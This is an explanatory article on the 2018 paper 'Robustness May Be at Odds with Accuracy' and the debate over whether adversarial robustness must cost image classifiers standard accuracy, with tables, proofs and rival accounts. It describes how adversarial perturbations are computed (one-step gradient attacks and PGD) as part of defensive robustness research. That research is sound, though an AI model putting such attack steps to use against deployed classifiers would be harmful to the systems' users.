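# "Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy": the 2018 paper, the dispute over its tradeoff, and the robustness library

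## Adversarial training and the accuracy it costs

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) is a machine learning paper by Dimitris Tsipras, Shibani Santurkar, Logan Engstrom, Alexander Turner and Aleksander Mądry, all of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It concerns image classifiers, programs that assign pictures labels such as "cat" or "truck". Someone who knows how an ordinary classifier works can make it mislabel a picture by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Some training methods reduce this well-known weakness, but the paper argues that a classifier that withstands such changes tends to make more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

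*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that comes from a small, well-crafted change to an original input and makes a network give a wrong answer. For example, a network that correctly labels a photograph of a panda might mislabel an altered copy, though the two pictures can look identical to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues gave an early report of the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the change that most increased a network's error, and found that the same change could also fool a second network trained on different images.

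A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) produced the effect in a single step in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They calculated how the error of GoogLeNet, a large image network, responded to each pixel, then moved every pixel by 0.007 in whichever direction raised the error. That is about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, but it changed the network's answer. Their explanation is that if a network responds roughly linearly to its input, with *n* pixels of average weight *m*, then shifting each pixel by ε in the worst direction moves the output by ε*mn*. This total grows with the number of pixels, so it can be large in an image with many pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

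### Measuring robustness

Any claim about robustness needs a limit on how much the adversary can change an image, because an adversary without one could replace the panda with a bus. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, so a budget of 8/255 lets the adversary change every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between two images treated as lists of numbers, so the adversary can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over all of them. Both norms are only rough measures of whether two images look the same to a person. For example, a slight rotation barely alters how a picture looks but can be a huge change in either norm. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledged this and used the norms as the field's usual benchmark.

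Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when the adversary makes the worst change within the budget. Robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy on the same images, because the adversary can always leave an image unchanged.

Training works with a smoother quantity called the loss, which is high when the classifier gives little weight to the right label. Write *x* for an image, *y* for its label, θ for the network's adjustable weights and 𝒟 for the distribution that supplies the images. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small:

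$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

For robustness the target is the average of the worst-case loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big]$$

Here δ is the change to the image and Δ is the set of changes within the budget. A network that minimises the first expression is a standard model, and one that minimises the second is a robust model.

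### How adversarial training works

In the second expression, the adversary's maximisation over δ is nested inside the trainer's minimisation over θ. Adversarial training alternates between the two. Tsipras and colleagues used the version from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which does the inner maximisation by projected gradient descent (PGD). One round goes as follows.

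1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random starting point within its budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit. This is the "projection".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
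5. Update the network's weights on the altered images, with their original labels, as in ordinary training.

The next round starts again from the clean images, because the weights have changed and the old alterations may no longer be the worst ones. In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\Delta}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y;\theta)\big)\Big)$$

where Π is the projection and sgn keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they took 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1.

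The loss is a very irregular function of the pixels, so a search by small steps could easily stall well below the maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. The searches ended in many different places but at nearly the same loss, which suggests that a single run gets close to the highest loss any gradient-based attack would find. To justify step 5, they cited Danskin's theorem, a classical result that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't strictly hold for these networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their runs.

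PGD finds a harmful change to the input, but not necessarily the worst one, so any robust accuracy measured with it, including those below, is an upper estimate. For example, the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD.

### The costs people expected

By 2018 researchers knew that training a robust model takes more computation and can take more data. With seven PGD steps, each weight update takes roughly eight passes through the network instead of the one in ordinary training. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that even in a simple model of the data, robust learning can need far more examples than standard learning, whatever the training algorithm. Tsipras and colleagues took both requirements as given and asked, "Are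 these the only costs of adversarial robustness?" If so, anyone with enough computing power and data should always prefer the robust model.

It was reasonable to expect adversarial training to raise accuracy. Practitioners routinely train on shifted or flipped copies of their images, and this data augmentation usually raises accuracy. Adversarial training also adds altered copies, and it picks the ones the network currently handles worst, so it looked like the ideal form of augmentation. Goodfellow and colleagues had described it similarly, as a search for hard cases among noisy inputs. In their MNIST experiments, training on an even mix of clean and adversarial images cut one network's test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network had an error of 1.14% without adversarial training and averaged 0.782% with it.

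But those results came from an easy dataset and a weak one-step attack, and the larger network had been overfitting, which augmentation helps reduce. In the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues warned, while discussing a simple linear model, that adversarial training makes underfitting worse.

On harder datasets, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained on ImageNet, a large database of photographs, and varied how many of the 32 images in each batch were adversarial. Using more adversarial images raised accuracy under attack but lowered it on clean images, and they settled on 16 as a reasonable compromise. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% standard accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The drop was therefore already known in 2018, when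 Tsipras and colleagues measured it systematically and argued that it might be more than a defect of the training procedure.

### What the measurements found

"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" uses three datasets: MNIST and CIFAR-10, which were the usual choices, and Restricted ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet made for the paper. The full ImageNet was too demanding because ordinary training on it is already slow and the task is hard even without an adversary. Restricted ImageNet groups related ImageNet categories into nine broad classes (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect) and drops the rest. The dog class alone merges 118 of the original categories. For each dataset, a fixed network design was trained either normally or against PGD adversaries with various budgets, and the results were compared on test images.

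To check that the drop did not come merely from never showing the network a clean image, they also trained models on batches that were half unaltered and half adversarial, following the earlier advice from the ImageNet work. These are their 2018 figures for ℓ∞ budgets, in per cent:

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary training, standard accuracy | Ordinary training, robust accuracy | Half and half, standard accuracy | Half and half, robust accuracy | Adversarial training, standard accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
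|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.31 | 29.45 | 99.43 | 95.29 | 99.36 | 95.05 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 99.31 | 0.05 | 99.22 | 90.79 | 98.99 | 92.86 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.31 | 0.00 | 99.17 | 89.51 | 97.37 | 89.92 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 92.20 | 0.99 | 90.13 | 69.10 | 89.64 | 69.92 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 92.20 | 0.08 | 88.27 | 55.60 | 86.54 | 57.79 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.20 | 0.00 | 84.72 | 37.56 | 79.57 | 41.93 |

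The CIFAR-10 rows are the clearest evidence for the tradeoff. As the budget rises from 2/255 to 8/255, the standard accuracy of the adversarially trained model falls from 89.64% to 79.57%, compared with 92.20% for the standard model. At 8/255, the loss of nearly 13 points more than doubles the error rate, while robust accuracy rises from zero to 41.93%. Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is. Small budgets reduce standard accuracy much less. With an ℓ2 budget of 20/255, adversarial training lowers it by less than half a point and raises robust accuracy from 45.60% to 84.70%. Standard accuracy on Restricted ImageNet also declines as the training adversary grows stronger, although the paper plots those results and tabulates only the other two datasets.

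MNIST is less tidy. At the smallest ℓ∞ budget the adversarially trained model beat the standard one, 99.36% to 99.31%, and the half-and-half model did better still. The test set has 10,000 images, so these gains amount to five and twelve images, and it would be unwise to build much on them. They do fit what Goodfellow and colleagues had seen, and the same thing happened at the smallest ℓ2 budget. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 the cost appears on MNIST as well, at about two points. (One further MNIST table, for a linear classifier that separates fives from sevens, gives the robust model 70.05% standard and 74.65% robust accuracy on test images. That is impossible by definition, so one of the two numbers is presumably a misprint.)

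The amount of training data explains some of this. "Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" plots standard accuracy against the number of training images for models retrained on subsets of various sizes. With few images, adversarial training acted like data augmentation and sometimes improved standard accuracy, most visibly on MNIST. With enough images, the standard model was more accurate. The augmentation argument therefore holds only when training data are scarce. How the gap changes as the data keep growing became a central point in the later dispute.

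Mixing in clean images did not remove the tradeoff either. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the half-and-half model recovered about five points of standard accuracy but lost a little over four points of robust accuracy, which looks much more like moving along the tradeoff than escaping it. A weak attack can easily hide the lost robustness, as a larger ImageNet experiment in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) shows. Adding clean images to the training raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 78.0%. The mixed model also looked more robust against ten-step PGD, where its accuracy was 56.2%, compared with 52.5% for the model trained only on adversarial images. But against 2,000-step PGD, the mixed model scored 20.9% and the other 39.2%. Adversarial images can raise clean accuracy when that is the aim, as in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), where the network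 normalises clean and adversarial images separately.

The drop in standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 is probably due partly to the small network used in the 2018 experiments, rather than to anything fundamental. At the same budget of 8/255, that network lost nearly 13 points, while the one Mądry and colleagues used, which was ten times as wide, lost about 8, though the two experiments may differ in other ways. Mądry and colleagues had already found that robustness requires larger networks, and that very small ones trained against PGD can end up giving every input the same label.

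### From "no free lunch" to "may be at odds"

Tsipras and colleagues softened their wording over successive versions of the paper. They first posted it on 30 May 2018 as "There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness (But There Are Unexpected Benefits)". By the time it appeared as a poster at ICLR 2019, a major machine learning conference, it had its present, milder title, but they still wrote in the abstract that "there exists an inherent tension" between robustness and standard performance. In the version they posted on 9 September 2019, they changed "there exists" to "there may exist".

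The title's "may be" fits the evidence better than "is" would. All the accuracy figures come from one family of training methods on three image datasets, and more runs of those methods could not rule out a better one that keeps both standard and robust accuracy. The paper proves that no such method exists for only one task, which was constructed for the proof.

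## A task on which no classifier is both accurate and robust

The constructed task uses lists of numbers instead of pictures. Tsipras and colleagues set the label *y* to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first number in the list, *x*₁, equals *y* with probability *p* and −*y* otherwise. Each of the other *d* numbers comes from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η*y*, where η is small:

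$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1)$$

Suppose *p* is 0.95, *d* is 10,000 and η is 0.03. Then *x*₁ alone gives the right label 95% of the time. The sign of any one of the other numbers gives the right label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03*y* and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so its sign is right with probability Φ(3) = 99.87%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

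Suppose an ℓ∞ adversary can change every number by up to ε = 2η = 0.06, which is small compared with each weak feature's standard deviation of 1. If it moves all the weak features by 0.06 towards the wrong label, their mean goes from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, and the averaging classifier is right only 0.13% of the time. The adversary can't flip the sign of *x*₁, which would have to move by 1 to reach zero. A classifier that uses only *x*₁ therefore has 95% standard and robust accuracy.

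In this task, *x*₁ is a robust feature, meaning that it still predicts the label under attack. The weak features are non-robust. Together they predict the label better than *x*₁ does, but only when there is no attack.

### The theorem and its proof

Some cleverer way of combining the features might seem able to get 99% on both measures. Theorem 2.1 rules this out. If a classifier has standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then against an ℓ∞ adversary with ε ≥ 2η its robust accuracy is at most

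$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The proof needs only one attack, which subtracts 2η*y* from every weak feature. This gives the weak features of each class the distribution that the other class has without an attack. An attacked input with label +1 and a correct *x*₁ has +1 as its first number and weak features centred on −η. An unaltered input with label −1 and a misleading *x*₁ has the same distribution. A classifier can't distinguish the two inputs, but they have opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

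To turn this into a bound, let *a* be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs where *x*₁ is correct, and *b* its error rate on unaltered inputs where *x*₁ is misleading. Its overall standard error is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which is at most δ by assumption. Under the attack the two groups swap roles. Inputs with a correct *x*₁ now get the right answer at rate *b*, and inputs with a misleading *x*₁ get it at rate *a*. Since *p* is at least one half,

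$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\; pb+(1-p)a\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)b+pa\big]\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With *p* = 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy, the bound is also 95%, and it is tight because the classifier that uses only *x*₁ attains it. The bound is nearly tight at higher standard accuracies too. For example, a classifier that follows *x*₁ on a random fifth of inputs and the average on the rest has 98.9% standard accuracy and 19.1% robust accuracy.

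The proof depends only on how often the classifier gives each answer, so it covers deep networks as well as linear rules. More data wouldn't help, because the bound holds even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. In the data model of Schmidt and colleagues, by contrast, enough examples give both standard and robust accuracy. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the highest standard accuracy possible for a known distribution, combines *x*₁ with the weak features. With the numbers above, its standard accuracy is about 99.95%, and its accuracy under the attack is at most 0.6%.

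The tradeoff depends on the adversary being strong enough to make one class look like the other, which small changes to real photographs may never do. If η is 0.06 and ε is 0.03, the averaging classifier is almost never wrong on unaltered inputs, and the attack only reduces the mean of the weak features to 0.03*y*. The classifier is still 99.87% accurate under attack, so there is almost no tradeoff.

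The tradeoff can be mild even when the adversary can completely erase the weak features' signal. With η and ε both at 0.03, a classifier that uses the weak features' average when it is more than 0.02 from zero, and *x*₁ otherwise, has 99.2% standard accuracy and 93.0% robust accuracy. The severe tradeoff in the theorem requires an adversary that can fully reverse the signal.

### What ordinary training chooses

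A classifier can reach 95% standard and robust accuracy on this task, but standard training doesn't find it. Tsipras and colleagues prove this in Theorem 2.2 for a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier whose training penalises every example that doesn't fall clearly on the correct side of the boundary. They assume that η ≥ 4/√*d* (0.04 for 10,000 weak features), *p* ≤ 0.975 and the squares of the weights add up to 1. Standard training then gives more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy when ε ≥ 2η. Adversarial training gives accuracy *p* on both measures for any ε < 1.

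The weak features are interchangeable, so the best solution gives them all the same weight, treating them as one combined feature. At η = 4/√*d*, that feature has a mean of 4*y* and a standard deviation of 1. It almost never points to the wrong class, while *x*₁ does so at least 2.5% of the time. The optimal classifier therefore gives the combined feature at least as much weight as *x*₁, which lets it decide nearly every case. In adversarial training, each unit of weight on a weak feature gains η on average but loses ε to the adversary, so the best weight is zero.

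This also suggests why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, as Szegedy and colleagues had found. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way on this task will all rely on the same weak features, even if their training examples differ. An adversary who pushes those features towards the wrong label will fool all of them without knowing which one is in use.

### Fives, sevens and weak pixels

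The theorem is about invented data, so Tsipras and colleagues then looked for weak features in real images. They trained linear classifiers to separate handwritten fives from sevens in MNIST, with one weight per pixel and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. A pixel should help a robust classifier only if its correlation with the label is larger than the budget, because otherwise the adversary can cancel that correlation.

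The weights followed this pattern. The standard classifier used even very weakly correlated pixels, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a threshold. In absolute value, the weights added up to 41.08 for the standard classifier and 13.69 for the robust one. Multiplying that sum by the budget gives the most the adversary can move the classifier's output. On the training images, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 98.38% to 94.05% and raised robust accuracy from 13.69% to 76.05%. (The training figures are safer here, because the robust model's test figures include the apparent misprint mentioned earlier.)

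They also trained ordinary classifiers on only the most strongly correlated pixels. Adding weaker pixels raised standard accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, as the theory predicts. With only a few strong pixels, ordinary training produced more robust classifiers than adversarial training did.

The experiment supports the mechanism, but it is a fairly easy test because a linear classifier on two digits is close to the setting of the theorem. Some of the weak correlations could also be accidents of a finite training set. A deep network might also learn accidental patterns that don't help on new images, and giving up those patterns would not reduce its test accuracy.

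### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether the patterns that attacks exploit carry over to new images. The team included Tsipras, Engstrom and Mądry. They defined a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For a two-class problem with labels ±1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst change within the budget:

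$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0\qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but loses its correlation with the label, or reverses it, under attack.

Their main experiment starts with a standard model and its training images. For each image they chose a target class and used PGD to make a small change that led the model to answer with that class. They then gave the altered image the target class as its label. For example, a picture of a dog might get a change that makes the model answer "cat", and then the label "cat", although it still looks like a dog to anyone. They trained a new network on nothing but these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. These are the test accuracies, in per cent:

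| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The new network's training data had no systematic link between what a dog looks like to a person and the label "dog", but the network still recognised many dogs. It must have learned from the small changes, so those changes contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of the target class.

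In the random version, the attack might slightly shift the robust features too, and so leak some visible information about the target class. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh that found a small effect of this kind. The fixed version addresses this problem well because every class always gets the label of the next class, so a network that learned from the visible content would be systematically wrong on the test set. That makes its score of 43.7% more impressive than the random version's, although it is lower.

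They also ran the reverse experiment, building images that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained model used. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.40% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.20% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, compared with 95.25% and 4.49% for ordinary training on the original images. Removing features from the data therefore raised robust accuracy and lowered standard accuracy, without any adversarial training. Adversarial training still did much better, at 90.83% and 82.48%, so the filtered images captured only part of what the robust model had learned.

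The account also fits how attacks transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images made with one standard network. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

The experiment shows that networks use non-robust features and gain accuracy from them, but it doesn't prove that robustness must reduce accuracy, because other features might be able to replace the non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues describe a dataset on which ordinary training picks up non-robust features even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Not every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fool a network but from which a new network learns nothing, and Ilyas and colleagues accepted this.

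Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, raised a different objection by asking whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised learning (training with labels). They tested three methods that learn from images without labels, fitting a simple classifier on top of each. On CIFAR-10, in the worst case across the four training methods, including supervised learning, images with only non-robust features gave 31% of the accuracy that the raw images gave, compared with 79% for images with only robust features. They concluded that non-robust features are more like shortcuts tied to one way of training. That is a good reason not to treat these features as knowledge about dogs and cats, but it matters less for the tradeoff, which concerns classifiers trained with labels. Non-robust features do raise the test accuracy of those classifiers.

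Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) reproduced the relabelling result on five medical datasets in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. On a dataset of tissue slides, a network trained only on the relabelled images reached 59.24% accuracy, against 11% for guessing. Adversarial training on the same dataset lowered accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08%. But when the test images were blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded, the adversarially trained network reached 45.78%, compared with 24.89% for the standard one. Non-robust features can therefore fail without an adversary, so the standard accuracy they add may overstate their value in a hospital whose scanner produces slightly different images.

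### Superposition as a rival account

The explanation so far attributes the weakness to the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes it to how a network stores what it has learned. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case in which two features share one dimension. If each is rarely active, a suitable non-linear rule can recover both almost perfectly.

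Features that share dimensions interfere with one another because they can't all point in perpendicular directions, so activating one slightly activates others. Normally only a few are active at once, and the network can suppress the small errors. An adversary can activate many interfering features a little, so that their effects on one target feature add up. The attack on the weak features above also adds up small effects, but here the features used needn't have anything to do with the right answer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had already suggested this link between interference and adversarial attacks in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

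Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability rose with it, except for a dip when pairs of features pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Because Gorton and Lewis changed one quantity and measured the other, the experiments are strong evidence of a causal link within these small networks.

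The evidence from full-sized image networks is less direct, because nobody can yet directly control their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust ImageNet models more accurately than that of standard ones, which suggests that the robust models have less superposition. In the last stage of the network, images altered by PGD activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images. This is what their account predicts, but it doesn't show how much superposition contributes to the vulnerability.

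In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used an artificial task where they could calculate the best attack in advance. The attacks that PGD found closely matched it. When the network had enough dimensions to keep its classes separate, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Attacks transferred between networks 98% of the time when the data forced the networks into the same arrangement of features, and 5% of the time when it didn't. On CIFAR-10, interference predicted the pattern of attacks with a correlation of 0.89 when the researchers forced the network's output through two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions, one for each class. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

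The two accounts may be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak ones, and having fewer features reduced superposition. But the "non-robust" features in this experiment were just those with 1/30 of the strong features' amplitude, so it isn't surprising that the network dropped them.

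The accounts differ on whether a larger network would lose less accuracy when made robust. In the constructed task, the tradeoff comes from the data, so no network can avoid it, however large. If superposition is the main cause, robustness lowers accuracy because the network has to store fewer features, and a larger network should lose less. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimated the number of features in several image networks. Adversarial training reduced that number when the task was hard or the network small, but could increase it when the task was easy and the network had spare capacity. In the latter case, networks became more robust while storing more features, which contradicts the simple claim that robustness requires less superposition.

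## Whether the tradeoff is inherent

Theorem 2.1 proves that the tradeoff is unavoidable for at least one task, and the 2018 measurements show that adversarial training trades standard accuracy for robustness on real images. Neither result shows that a classifier can't have both high standard accuracy and high robust accuracy on natural images. Critics of Tsipras and colleagues mostly accept both results, but argue that the drop in standard accuracy on real images has a cause other than an inherent tradeoff.

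Several arguments that the tradeoff is not inherent start from human vision. People label photographs well and don't notice a change of a few brightness steps, so an accurate and robust classifier seems to exist already. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, and pointed out that people score lower than the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks gain accuracy from brittle features that people ignore. Human vision therefore shows that robustness is compatible with good accuracy, but perhaps not with the last few points of accuracy, which are the ones in dispute.

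### Classifiers that are too simple

A tradeoff can come from the type of classifier even when the task doesn't require one. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed a task in which each feature equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 51% and the opposite label otherwise. With 40,000 such features, their sum has a mean of 800 in the direction of the right label and a standard deviation of 200, so a classifier that predicts the sign of the sum is right more than 99.99% of the time. But an ℓ∞ adversary that can change each feature by up to 0.5 can move the sum by 20,000, which makes this classifier wrong on practically every input.

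Other linear classifiers don't escape the problem. Using fewer features gives the adversary less to push on but lowers standard accuracy, down to 51% for a single feature. For classifiers that add up any chosen subset of the features, Nakkiran proves that

$$(\text{error under attack})+(\text{standard error})^{\gamma}\ge 1$$

for some constant γ. As the standard error approaches zero, the error under attack must approach 100%.

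A slightly more complex classifier removes the tradeoff by rounding the features to +1 or −1 before adding them up. Rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, so the classifier's robust accuracy equals its standard accuracy. Rounding can't remove the tradeoff in the 2018 task, because Theorem 2.1 covers every classifier, including those that process the input first.

Nakkiran concedes that this example may be unsatisfying, since rounding only works when features take two values. A further construction has no such shortcut. The input is a string of random bits plus one extra number, and the label is a function of the bits that no fast program can compute noticeably better than by guessing. The extra number reveals the label, but it is small enough for the adversary to erase. A standard classifier can read the label from that number. A perfect robust classifier also exists, but it has to compute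 the function, which takes exponential time and is therefore impractical for large inputs.

Some evidence suggests that size matters for real networks too. As mentioned earlier, a wider network lost less accuracy on CIFAR-10. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues saw a similar effect on MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). They used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs for an image and for its altered copy. At its strongest setting, TRADES lowered a small network's standard accuracy from 99.20% to 97.54%, while a larger network's rose from 99.51% to 99.59%.

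But lack of capacity probably isn't the main problem on CIFAR-10. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that deep networks can fit even randomly labelled data, so it is odd to call them too simple. The CIFAR-10 results of Yang and colleagues support this. Their adversarially trained network had about 93% robust accuracy on its training images and 43.5% on test images. It had enough capacity to be robust on the images it had seen, but most of that robustness didn't carry over to new ones. (It may have memorised the training images, in which case a rule that works on new images could still need a larger network.)

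### How far apart the classes are

The proof of Theorem 2.1 works because the adversary can make one class look like the other. Yang and colleagues tested whether this could happen on real datasets by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. These are the smallest distances they found, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Between training images | From test to training images | Twice the usual budget |
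|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

The smallest distance between images of different classes has to be compared with twice the perturbation budget, because both images can move towards each other. On CIFAR-10, the budget is 0.031, and twice that is less than a third of the smallest distance. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

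If images from different classes are always at least 2*r* apart, there is an accurate classifier that withstands changes smaller than *r*. The proof constructs one that assigns each input to the class containing the closest image. An unaltered dog picture is at distance zero from the dog class and at least 2*r* from every other class. After a change smaller than *r*, it is still less than *r* from the dog class and more than *r* from the rest, so the classifier still labels it a dog.

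Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff isn't intrinsic to image classification. Their proof that a classifier can be both robust and accurate is sound, but that classifier needs the distance to every possible image of each class, not just the ones in the training set. Their measurements show that a test image is far from the training images of other classes, but not that it is close to any training image of its own class, so they don't provide a usable way to classify it.

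The measurements are also weak evidence about images in general, because a sample from the 2018 task would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two examples with opposite labels will typically differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, while the adversary can change each feature by only 0.06. The sample therefore looks well separated, even though Theorem 2.1 applies to its distribution. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two examples are far apart in the ℓ∞ norm, whether or not their classes overlap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution.

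They also looked at why existing methods fall short, and found large gaps between training and test accuracy. To reduce these gaps, they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it relies less on any one part. On SVHN, this raised a TRADES model's standard accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%, so at least some of the tradeoff there came from poor training.

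Dropout helped less on CIFAR-10. The best standard accuracy of any adversarially trained model with dropout was 86.43%, with 49.01% robust accuracy. That was still more than seven points below ordinary training, which reached 93.81% without dropout and 93.87% with it.

Tsipras and colleagues had already allowed that perfectly accurate and robust classifiers might exist for a given benchmark. They reply that the networks people train might still get their accuracy from non-robust features, and would lose some of that accuracy when robust training removes those features. This reply is reasonable, but it means dropping the stronger claim that natural images make the tradeoff unavoidable. The remaining claim is about current networks and training methods, and Yang and colleagues largely agree with it.

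### Too little data

Raghunathan and colleagues argue that robust training can lower accuracy simply because the training set is finite, even when a perfect classifier exists and every altered example has the right label. They show this in a small regression problem, where the learner predicts a number instead of a class.

Suppose the right answer for an input (*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) is *x*₁ + *x*₃, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The learner sees only the input (0, 0, 1), with the answer 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, (0, 0, 1). If an altered input, (1, 1, 0), is added, whose right answer is also 1, the learner picks (½, ½, 1) by the same rule. The error in the first weight has fallen from 1 to ½, but the second weight, which was right, is now wrong by ½.

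Whether this exchange reduces the error depends on the data. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ vary independently around zero, with average squares λ₁ and λ₂, the expected squared error goes from λ₁ to (λ₁ + λ₂)/4, which is an increase when λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 9, the error rises from 1 to 2.5, even though the learner has received only correct information. If λ₁ and λ₂ were equal, the extra example would reduce the error. With enough varied examples, the learner would find the true weights and the tradeoff would disappear, unlike in the 2018 task, where it persists even with unlimited data.

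The example also suggests a remedy. The learner spread the correction evenly over two weights because it didn't know that errors in the second are more costly. Unlabelled inputs contain that information, since they show how much each number varies. Robust self-training uses them as follows:

1. Train a standard model on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled images.
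3. Train a new model adversarially on both collections, usually with a term for accuracy on the unaltered images as well.

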